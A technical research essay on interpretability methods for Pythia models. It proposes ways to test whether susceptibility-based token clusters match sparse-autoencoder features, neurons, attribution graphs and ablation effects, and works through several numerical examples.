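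Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence to the published comparison in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of a version of Pythia-70M, from three random starts. With 64 features active per token, 64% of the features reappeared in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active features and to 3% with 256, when most of the dictionary rarely fired. Sparsity can therefore matter as much as dictionary size, so a comparison between sizes should hold it constant.

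Feature stability also depended heavily on training time. Among features that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. This is a reason for caution if the published comparison used the SAEs that Lan and colleagues trained on only 100 million tokens.

Lim and colleagues could also predict stability from a single run. Their best predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Using crowding alone, they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency. Splitting might contribute to this, since the fragments of a split feature share a direction, but that is a conjecture.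 Crowding could help flag which of the 259 matches rest on features that a new run would probably not reproduce.

### Clusters also depend on settings

Both the SAE and the susceptibility clusters depend on arbitrary choices. The choices made in clustering affect the number and size of the clusters, and some limit what the algorithm can find.

At each step, Gordon and colleagues search only the 10,000 or so tokens that the random walk reaches from its starting point, so a pattern with 30,000 examples in the sample can't form a single cluster. If its examples are evenly spread, the best group will usually include every token the walk reached, and the algorithm will discard it as part of the main body. This may explain why they label a region of full stops at the end of ordinary sentences on their map of the data but give no cluster for it. An SAE could easily have a feature for such full stops,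 and the comparison would never test it.

Very small patterns have the opposite problem. Each token is linked to its 45 nearest neighbours, so every token in a group of 30 must have at least 16 links to tokens outside the group. The group will look poorly separated however distinctive it is. Using 15 neighbours would make such groups easier to find, but would probably break up some of the larger ones.

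Like *and*, several other patterns appear in more than one cluster. Closing double quotation marks in ordinary text have four clusters, as does the bracket that opens an HTML tag. If one SAE feature covered all four bracket clusters, the comparison would count four matches, while a coarser clustering would count one. If the SAE had no such feature, the comparison would count four failures instead of one. The random starting points also add variation. Gordon and colleagues found their results robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but they acknowledge that other settings could move the cluster boundaries. Even small moves could matter for a feature whose recall is close to 0.8.

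### A test across sizes

A better comparison would plot the match rate against dictionary size instead of reporting a single rate. One could train SAEs on Pythia-14M itself with, say, 1,024, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 features, using five random starts for each size and keeping the training text and the number of active features the same. One would also need to repeat the clustering with different numbers of neighbours, search ranges and random starts.

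Each cluster should then be compared with small groups of features as well as single ones. A simple way to build a group is to start with the feature that has the highest F1 score, repeatedly add the feature that most improves the group's F1 score, and stop at a fixed number of features. As with single features, the final score should come from documents not used to choose the features. In the example at the start of this section, three features would reach a recall of only 0.75 and a fourth would bring it to 0.90, so the result should be reported for several limits, such as one, two, four and eight features.

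Matching clusters to groups of features makes a good baseline even more important. A dictionary of 98,304 features contains about $4 \times 10^{18}$ possible groups of four, and a large dictionary with a feature for almost every common word could cover many clusters word by word. The random token groups from the previous section, which contain the same tokens as the real clusters, should go through the same search at every dictionary size.

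Suppose that between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the match rate for single features falls from 60% to 30%, while the rate for groups of four stays at 70%. If the baseline for groups stays at 40%, feature splitting probably explains the fall, and the 30-point difference between groups and their baseline doesn't depend on dictionary size. If the baseline instead rises from 40% to 70%, the apparent agreement in the largest dictionary comes from having so many features to combine. A difference that appeared at only one dictionary size or with only one clustering would be weak evidence, particularly if the researchers chose that setting after seeing the results.

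### Nested dictionaries and groups of features

Matryoshka SAEs try to avoid the choice of size by learning several sizes together. The features have a fixed order, and training asks the first $m_1$ of them to rebuild the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_j \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:m_j} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

Here $\hat{h}_{1:m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ features. If a general months feature in the smallest group skips *March*, the reconstruction error at that level now rises, because the narrow *March* feature isn't available there to compensate. In Zhang and colleagues' model, once the general feature is in place, a more specific feature is worth using only if the detail it adds, $\alpha^2$, exceeds the penalty $\lambda$, and the number of family members present no longer matters. They offer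 this as a heuristic argument, which assumes that the smallest group learns the general direction.

These SAEs would suit clusters that correspond to broad categories, but they don't remove the need for the test above, because the experimenter still chooses the levels and a cluster may fall between them. Their curve would also need a different interpretation, because every feature in the smaller dictionary is also in the larger one. If a feature's activity is the same at each level, the best single match can't get worse as the dictionary grows, so a flat or rising curve would be partly a consequence of the design.

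The alternative is to keep an ordinary SAE and group its features before looking at the clusters. For stitching, Leask and colleagues linked features of a small and a large SAE whenever their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and treated each connected set of features as a group. This works better than comparing the large SAE's features with each other. In the months example, two narrow features have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ with each other and $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ with the general feature. With $\alpha = 0.8$, these are 0.61 and 0.78, so the narrow features would not be linked directly, but both link to the general feature in the smaller dictionary and end up in the same group.

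Such groups exist before the comparison starts, so it doesn't require searching through combinations, and a match is much less likely to arise by chance. But the threshold is another choice, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead of 0.7 for a different model. Long chains of links could also join features that have little in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappear individually but together span much the same part of activation space in each run, which gives some support for using groups of features. Different runs seem to divide up the same space in different ways. But that space has an effective dimension around 60% of the full activation space, so the result doesn't show that a particular group of four features would reappear. They also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often across runs, and these reconstructed activations about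 as well as ordinary SAEs. Matching clusters to the features of such an SAE would reduce the effect of random initialization, but not of dictionary size.

### Matching neurons instead

Pythia-14M has 3,072 neurons in its MLP layers, a number fixed by the model's design. If neurons are as interpretable as some researchers now believe, clusters could be matched to them instead of to dictionary features, which would remove both the choice of dictionary size and the dependence on a second training run.

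Cammarata estimated that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

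Neurons would probably be too broad to match a cluster, unlike features in a large SAE dictionary, which are so narrow that covering a cluster takes a union of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons have most of their effect at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If a neuron counts as firing on its top 3% of tokens, it fires on 23,400 tokens in a sample of 780,000. Even if those include every token in an average cluster, the neuron's precision is only about 4%. A good match would require a much higher threshold or an intersection of neurons that fire together only on the cluster.

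The favourable evidence also comes from models hundreds or thousands of times larger than Pythia-14M. Cammarata found that neurons in smaller vision models cover coarser categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. In Gemma 3, inneratom-ai found that the smallest model needs 38% of its neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact, compared with 21.5% for the largest. Both results suggest that neurons in a very small model would be less selective. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, but attributes much of the older pessimism to poor tools.

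It may be better to match neurons by what they contribute to the output than by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token *John* in two unrelated contexts, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Susceptibilities also concern the prediction of a token, so a natural test would be whether a neuron active at *in* raises the probability of *March*, and whether it does so across the cluster of months. This test would also avoid the mismatch in token position that affects the published comparison.

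Comparing clusters with neurons can't settle the question alone, because neurons belong only to the MLP layers, while 24 of the 32 components behind the Pythia-14M clusters appear to be attention heads. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, a cluster that depends mainly on attention might match a residual-stream direction but no neuron. Neurons would be a useful point on the curve, because the size of that dictionary wasn't chosen for the comparison, but a cluster that matches no neuron could still match an SAE feature.

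## How could token clusters be tested against attribution graphs?

An attribution graph traces how features combine to produce one prediction. Comparing graphs could therefore show whether a model predicts the tokens in a cluster in the same way, even if no single feature matches the cluster. Using graphs would also remove the mismatch in token position, because the graph and the susceptibility for *March* in *She will leave in March* both concern the prediction made at *in*. Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters only with SAE features, and there appears to be no published comparison with attribution graphs.

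### Replacing the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat m^\ell$ are

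$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat m^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with an SAE, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features, but here the error is summed over all layers.

Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter by writing to several layers, because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. For the analogy *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But a shorter graph can be less faithful. In the single-layer graph,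 Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not show this.

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the 50% figure excludes its mistakes and its most confident predictions.

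A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each earlier position) and the denominators that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder has captured the computation.

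### Edges, influence and pruning

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. With attention and rescaling frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d^{\,\ell}_s\right)^{T} J_\ell\, e_t,$$

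where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, $d^{\,\ell}_s$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes from one to the other through attention heads and the residual stream. With single-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses that version for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters.

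Suppose a feature for *leave* has strength 2, and an attention head at *in* gives half its attention to *leave*. Suppose also that multiplying the feature's direction by the head's value and output weights, and then by the direction an upcoming-date feature reads, gives 0.6. The edge from the *leave* feature to the upcoming-date feature then has weight 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is an entry of

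$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I.$$

For example, suppose the output *March* gets 60% of its input from the date feature and 40% from an error node, and the date feature gets 70% of its input from *leave* and 30% from *in*. The influence on the output is then 0.6 for the date feature, 0.4 for the error node, 0.42 for *leave* and 0.18 for *in*. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so 40% of the influence can't be traced any further back.

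The replacement score is the share that leads all the way back to the prompt, here 0.6. Completeness, a more lenient measure, is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. On the prompt *Examiner interviews are available via*, which the model completes with *telephone*, the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for the single-layer graph.

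Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before reading it. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model by switching off features on 20 prompts. A feature's influence on a later feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching it off. In a separate test, the replacement model's response to a disturbance was fairly close to the original's one layer later, but the two diverged over further layers. That may be less of a problem in Pythia-14M, which has only six layers.

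### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head's query and key weights determine where it attends, while its value and output weights determine what information it carries from there. An attribution graph with frozen attention covers only what information the head carries.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with *Sally*. The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first *Sally* to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to *Sally* instead of some other word, which is the interesting part of induction.

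Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, whereas a susceptibility comes from varying all of a head's weights, including those that determine where it attends. The two methods could therefore disagree about induction even if both worked perfectly. Suppose a susceptibility cluster contains many different tokens that the model predicts by repeating an earlier sequence. In the graph for *Sally*, features for that name lead to a feature that promotes it, and the graph for a repeated *cat* has the same structure but with features for *cat*. The two graphs have almost no features in common, because the step they share, finding the earlier occurrence, happens in the frozen attention patterns.

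Frozen attention can also make the graphs of different computations look alike. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with *B*, the graph shows little more than a copy of *B* from the list of options. The graph could look much the same when the model repeats an earlier label *B*, although only the multiple-choice question requires it to work out the correct answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added part of the missing information. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at the current position, $h_q$, and at the earlier position, $h_k$, with a matrix $W_{QK}$ of the head's weights in between. An SAE can write both vectors as sums of features, so the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

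$$h_q^{T} W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(h_q)\, f_j(h_k)\; d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads appeared to search both for any name and for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at *Sally* in the attention calculation of selected heads, roughly 3% to 10% of the total. The model then stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted generic names for aunts.

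Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because information can pass through a long chain of heads between two features. They avoided such chains by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. But this makes steps through the MLP layers nonlinear, so an edge may apply only to the prompt being studied.

These contributions could be compared with susceptibilities without matching any features. For each token in context, an analyst could add up each head's contributions across the graph, which would give 24 numbers for Pythia-14M, one per attention head. The susceptibility vector also appears to have one number per head. The two sets need not agree for a single token, because contributions measure what a head carries, while susceptibilities measure how its weights affect the loss. But if clusters reflect shared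 mechanisms, tokens in the same cluster should also have similar head contributions.

Some gaps remain. Attention to each position depends on the scores at all the others, so explaining a high score at *Sally* doesn't fully explain why other positions received less attention. Pythia models also encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which makes $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a newer method that finds interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys interact. The method measures how much each part contributes to an attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained.

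### Gradient clusters and their circuits

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while an average susceptibility cluster has 976 tokens, each with its own prompt. Two earlier projects show how to connect a cluster of tokens to a circuit, although they mainly used loss gradients instead of susceptibilities.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that language models learn many separate skills, which they call quanta. To look for these skills, they grouped tokens by the gradient of the loss, which indicates how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction of that token. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

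They took 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set and calculated the gradients in Pythia-70M, excluding the embedding, unembedding and normalisation weights. They defined the similarity of two tokens as $1-\arccos(c)/\pi$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their gradients. They then formed 400 clusters using spectral clustering, which groups items by the main patterns in the table of pairwise similarities.

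Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1, so the model gave each correct token a probability above 90%. The model may have no mechanism for predicting tokens that it predicts badly. They also removed tokens that could be predicted by induction, meaning those that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, partly because these were very common and partly because they were hard to cluster together in early experiments. Induction is therefore difficult to handle with gradient clusters as well as with attribution graphs.

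Most of the clusters involved predicting the same token, usually for a coherent reason. Some were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on a small network trained on 500 known subtasks. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average, but the cluster sizes didn't follow the true frequencies of the subtasks. They call gradients a crude way to detect shared mechanisms, and think it is probably unrealistic to assume that each token depends on a single skill.

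Gordon and colleagues write that gradient clusters and susceptibility clusters would be formally related if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, like the bowl in the first section rather than the valley. Real networks have many valley-like directions, so a result for gradient clusters doesn't necessarily hold for susceptibility clusters.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) went further in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by producing a circuit for each cluster. They scaled the gradient method up to 100,000 tokens by compressing each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and using a faster clustering algorithm. In other experiments, they clustered 8,192 tokens by activations or by the effects of features on the prediction. They included tokens with a loss of up to 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment, and again tried to exclude induction.

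For the circuits, they trained SAEs with 32,768 features on each attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer of Pythia-70M. They measured a feature's importance by how much the loss on the correct token would change if they set the feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so they estimated the change from the gradient:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx -a_i\, \frac{\partial \ell_{xy}}{\partial a_i},$$

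where $a_i$ is the feature's strength. For a more accurate estimate, they averaged the gradient over ten values between the feature's actual strength and zero. To get a circuit for a whole cluster, they added up each feature's effects over all positions in a text, averaged the totals over the texts in the cluster, and kept the features and connections above a threshold. They treated the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes too.

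This pipeline produced thousands of circuits, but Marks and colleagues validated the method mainly on other tasks. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance from layer 2 onwards, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They also removed 55 seemingly irrelevant features from a classifier that was meant to identify professions but relied on gender. Its accuracy on professions rose from 62% to 88.5%. They call evaluating the clusters and their circuits an important open problem.

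The two fully annotated cluster circuits each combined different mechanisms. One cluster consisted of predictions of *to* before a verb. The model used one set of features after words that can come directly before an infinitive, as in *excited to*, and another after objects, as in *asked us to*. In the other cluster, the model continued a numbered sequence, using both general features for the next number and, despite the attempt to filter out induction, narrow induction features for particular repeated patterns.

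A circuit averaged over a cluster's tokens can't show whether the model uses the same mechanism for all of them. If the circuit contains two sets of features, the model may use both sets for every token, or one set for half the tokens and the other set for the rest. In the second case, the cluster should arguably be split in two. To test whether a cluster has a single mechanism, we need a separate attribution graph for each token.

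### Comparing graphs across prompts

Graphs for different prompts are hard to compare because different features can have the same role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with *during* and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features were less general in larger transcoders. This feature splitting, discussed in the previous section, could make two graphs look unrelated when they describe nearly the same process.

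Researchers usually group related features in an attribution graph by hand, into what are called supernodes. Several projects have tried to automate this grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims mainly to reduce the human labour. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) groups and labels features with a simple pipeline, without using their layer, position or connections. It also takes a first step towards comparing graphs made from transcoder features with graphs made from neurons.

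*ADAG* (2026) is probably the most useful for comparing prompts. It groups features by their attribution profiles (what influences them and what they influence) across a set of prompts. In a test on questions about capital cities, it formed 64 groups for Llama 3.1 8B. Groups that stay the same across prompts could serve as shared units for comparing graphs. But these projects are meant to make graphs easier to read, not to test whether an independently chosen set of tokens shares a mechanism.

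Another approach is to average over prompts. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight between two features by a measure of how strongly they are active together. This gives a general map of the transcoder but leaves out connections through attention. The map would also mix separate mechanisms together, as the average circuits of Marks and colleagues do.

### A proposed test

A direct test could have four steps:

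1. Sample 50 tokens in context from each cluster, all from different documents. For each one, find the same token outside the cluster, if possible after the same preceding token and in the same type of text. Also sample tokens from other clusters.
2. For each token $y$ in context $x$, give the model only $x$ and build the graph backwards from the output score for $y$.
3. Add up each feature's influence over all positions, so that every graph becomes a list with one number per feature.
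4. Calculate the cosine similarity between lists, and average it over pairs within the cluster, pairs that link the cluster to the same token elsewhere, and pairs that link it to other clusters.

Higher graph similarity within a cluster than between clusters would be weak evidence, because many clusters consist mainly of one token. The more important comparison is with graphs for the same token outside the cluster, which applies the earlier token-identity baseline to graphs.

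In this small example with four features, the first two prompts belong to a cluster of months, and the third leads to the same token as the first but with a different use.

| Prompt and next token | Upcoming date | Promotes *March* | Promotes *April* | Civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *She will leave in* → *March* | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| *The shop opened in* → *April* | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| *Dr King spoke at the* → *March* | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

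Each list has a squared length of 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The similarity of the first two prompts is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8, and the similarity of the first and third is 0.09/0.45 = 0.2. The graphs support the cluster because the model's route to *March* as a month is closer to its route to *April* than to its route to the other *March*.

### Weights, split features and errors

The result depends heavily on each feature's weight. If the date and civil rights features in the example had an influence of 0.3, and the features that promote a particular token had 0.6, the two similarities would swap. The first prompt would then have a similarity of 0.2 with *April* and 0.8 with the other *March*. This could easily happen in practice, because features in late layers often promote specific tokens and are right next to the output. Calculating the similarities separately for early and late layers would help.

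Features for the type of text can also dominate the comparison. Ameisen and colleagues mention features for maths problems in general, which would make the graphs for any two maths problems look similar. Taking the controls from the same type of text reduces this problem, and subtracting their average list before comparing would reduce it further.

The influence matrix $B$ uses absolute values, so a feature that makes *March* more likely counts the same as one that makes it less likely. The effects that Marks and colleagues estimate keep their sign, so they are a better choice for the lists. They also take little compute, since in the simplest version a single backward pass through the network gives the effects of all the features. The analyst would then need full graphs only to check whether the features are connected in the same way.

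Split features need a more forgiving measure of similarity. One option is

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u^{T} K v}{\sqrt{u^{T} K u}\,\sqrt{v^{T} K v}},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two prompts and $K_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the directions that features $i$ and $j$ write. Suppose the date feature in the example splits into one for journeys and one for openings. The first two prompts then have no features in common, and their ordinary similarity falls from 0.8 to 0. If the two new features write directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the other features are unrelated, the formula gives 0.36 × 0.8/0.45 = 0.64. However, it also gives credit to features that write similar directions in response to very different contexts, so the controls must go through the same calculation. Fixed groups of features, chosen before anyone looks at the clusters, would be an alternative.

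Error nodes in one graph can't be matched to nodes in another. Leaving them out of a comparison assumes that the unexplained part of each computation resembles the explained part. If errors account for half the influence in two graphs, a similarity of 0.8 describes only the other half. The share of errors may also vary with the type of text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Many susceptibility clusters come from code, LaTeX and generated maths problems, so each cluster should be compared with controls that have a similar share of error.

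Pruning can make similar graphs look different, because a feature with almost the same influence in both may fall just above the threshold in one and just below it in the other. For one prompt about an acronym, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. It is safer to compare unpruned graphs and prune them only to make them easier to read. This may be impractical with large models, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes to save memory. A small model should stay under that limit, since a prompt of 60 tokens with 100 active features at each position would have 6,000 feature nodes.

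The average similarity between attribution graphs can hide a mixture of mechanisms, as in the cluster of *to*. Suppose half of a cluster's tokens depend on one mechanism and half on another, with a similarity of 0.8 between graphs for the same mechanism and 0.1 between graphs for different mechanisms. The average is about 0.45, the same as if every pair had a similarity of 0.45. The full distribution of similarities would distinguish the two cases.

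Susceptibility clusters also include tokens that the model predicts badly, whereas Michaud et al. and Marks et al. filtered such tokens out. If Pythia-14M gives *March* a probability of 2%, a graph traced back from *March* describes a minor part of a computation that mostly favours other words. Results for well-predicted tokens should therefore be reported separately from the rest.

### Which models are suitable?

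The test would be easiest to run first on Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues have already clustered tokens by their susceptibilities in this model, and Marks and colleagues have released SAEs for its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, so a first version would need no new training.

Another advantage of the circuits of Marks and colleagues is that they don't freeze the attention patterns, so a feature's estimated effect includes its effect on where later heads attend. In the Aunt Sally example, the estimated effect of a feature that marks *Sally* as the name of an aunt could include its role in attracting attention, which an ordinary attribution graph would leave out. But their attention SAEs have 127 to 215 active features per token, so even unrelated prompts may share many features.

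The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds and displays attribution graphs for models that have trained transcoders, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides tools for training cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. The compute needed is roughly proportional to the transcoder's number of weights, so a cross-layer transcoder for Pythia-14M with 16,384 features per layer, trained on the same amount of text, would need about a thousandth as much. It would therefore be realistic to train several, with different sizes and random initializations, and check whether the results agree.

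Clusters that depend on induction should have separate results, whichever model is used. If they score poorly with frozen attention but well when the lists include the pairs of features that attract attention, the graphs were missing the relevant step. If they score poorly in both cases, the clusters themselves become more doubtful.

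## Does a match mean a shared mechanism?

A cluster and a feature can cover the same tokens without sharing a mechanism inside the network. Overlap scores only measure where a feature fires, and attribution graphs describe the network through a transcoder that leaves out part of the computation. Finding out whether the model uses a feature to make the predictions in a cluster requires changing the network and checking which predictions get worse.

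### Three explanations of a match

*States* after *United* is a convenient example, because the phrase has clusters of its own and several kinds of feature could match them.

The cluster and the feature may share only a surface property of the text. The feature fires on the token *States* wherever it appears, so it covers the cluster, but it would fire just as strongly in *several States objected*.

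A matching cluster and feature could also reflect the same real pattern in the data but depend on different mechanisms in the model. Suppose the feature fires at *States* only after *United*, and the model uses it to predict what comes next, such as *Senate*. The susceptibilities come from the previous step, when the model predicted *States*, and that prediction may depend on quite different weights. If so, the model could lose its ability to predict *States* after *United* and still use the phrase to predict *Senate*.

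Finally, the cluster and the feature could reflect the same mechanism. For example, a feature active at *United* might raise the probability of *States*, and the heads and MLP layers that compute or use this feature might be the ones whose weights matter most for that prediction.

The theory behind the clusters is compatible with both a shared pattern and a shared mechanism. Gordon and colleagues derive clusters from modes of the data and from the model's responses to them, whatever produces those responses. The explanations differ in what they predict under intervention:

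| The cluster and feature share | If someone removes the feature | If someone damages the components that respond most distinctively to the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A surface property | Loss rises no more on the cluster than on the same tokens elsewhere | The feature fires as before |
| A data pattern, handled by separate means | Loss on the cluster hardly changes, though other predictions may suffer | Loss on the cluster rises, but the feature still works |
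| One mechanism | Loss rises mainly on the cluster | Loss on the cluster rises because the feature weakens or loses its effect |

### Removing the feature

The direct test is to subtract the matched feature from the residual stream and run the rest of the network as usual. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i(h)$ and direction $d_i$, the altered vector is

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

This leaves everything else in place, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The effect on a token in context is the rise in its loss,

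$$\Delta_i(xy) = \ell_{xy}(\text{feature } i \text{ removed}) - \ell_{xy}(\text{original}).$$

Removing a feature at *States* can't change the loss on *States*, because the model has already made that prediction. Gordon and colleagues appear to have measured features at the clustered token itself, so removing the feature in each of their 259 matches only at that token would have exactly zero effect on the token's loss. An informative test must remove features that fire earlier, at *United* or elsewhere in the context. It also needs clusters and features from the same model, and both already exist for Pythia-70M.

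A rise in loss on the cluster means little by itself. The feature might help predict *States* in every context, or the model might react badly to losing any active feature. The test therefore needs two comparisons, one with the same tokens outside the cluster and one with a control feature. With made-up numbers:

| Feature removed | Rise in loss on the cluster | Rise on the same tokens elsewhere | Difference |
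|---|---|---|---|
| Matched feature | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Control feature | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The effect specific to the match is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. If it were close to zero, the feature would be no more important to the cluster than the control.

A fair control feature comes from the same layer and fires at the same positions with similar strength. Subtracting a feature that never fires near the cluster does nothing, so it makes a poor comparison. The examples outside the cluster also need a starting loss similar to those inside it, because the same disturbance affects the loss of confident and uncertain predictions differently. This may be hard to arrange for *States*, which is very predictable after *United* and much less so elsewhere. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of the change in loss would help.

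Ji and colleagues ran an experiment of this form on brackets in Pythia-1B. They identified a 24-dimensional subspace in which the model keeps track of open brackets, then removed it from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy on closing brackets in new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is a lenient control, because random directions usually carry little of the activation, but the gap is very large. In another test, removing the subspace in the early layers also lowered accuracy on brackets in natural text, from 83.6% to 58.2%, although they had fitted the subspace only to synthetic strings.

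It is unclear whether anyone has run the test on susceptibility clusters. Gordon and colleagues defined a match by where a feature fires, without removing anything. Marks and colleagues came close by estimating how much each feature contributed to the loss across a cluster of tokens, but they formed those clusters from gradients, activations or feature effects.

Even a clear positive result would show only that the model needs the feature to predict the cluster's tokens. The tokens might still have similar susceptibilities for some other reason. To test this, one could remove the feature throughout and compute the susceptibilities again. If the feature belongs to the mechanism behind the cluster, the vectors of the cluster's tokens should change more than those of the control tokens, and the cluster may break up. This would take much more compute than measuring losses, so it makes sense only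 for the few matches that pass the first test.

### How redundancy can hide an effect

A feature may still be part of the mechanism even if removing it has no effect. Suppose two features each add 4 to the log-odds of *States*, and everything else contributes −2. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the total log-odds.

| Features left | Log-odds of *States* | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
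| Both | 6 | 0.002 | – |
| One | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Neither | −2 | 2.127 | 2.12 |

Removing either feature alone worsens the prediction by 0.12, so someone who tested them separately would expect removing both to worsen it by about 0.25. The actual effect is more than eight times that. The prediction is so confident that removing one of its two sources of support makes little difference, even if nothing in the network adapts. Many clusters of fixed phrases probably consist of predictions like this.

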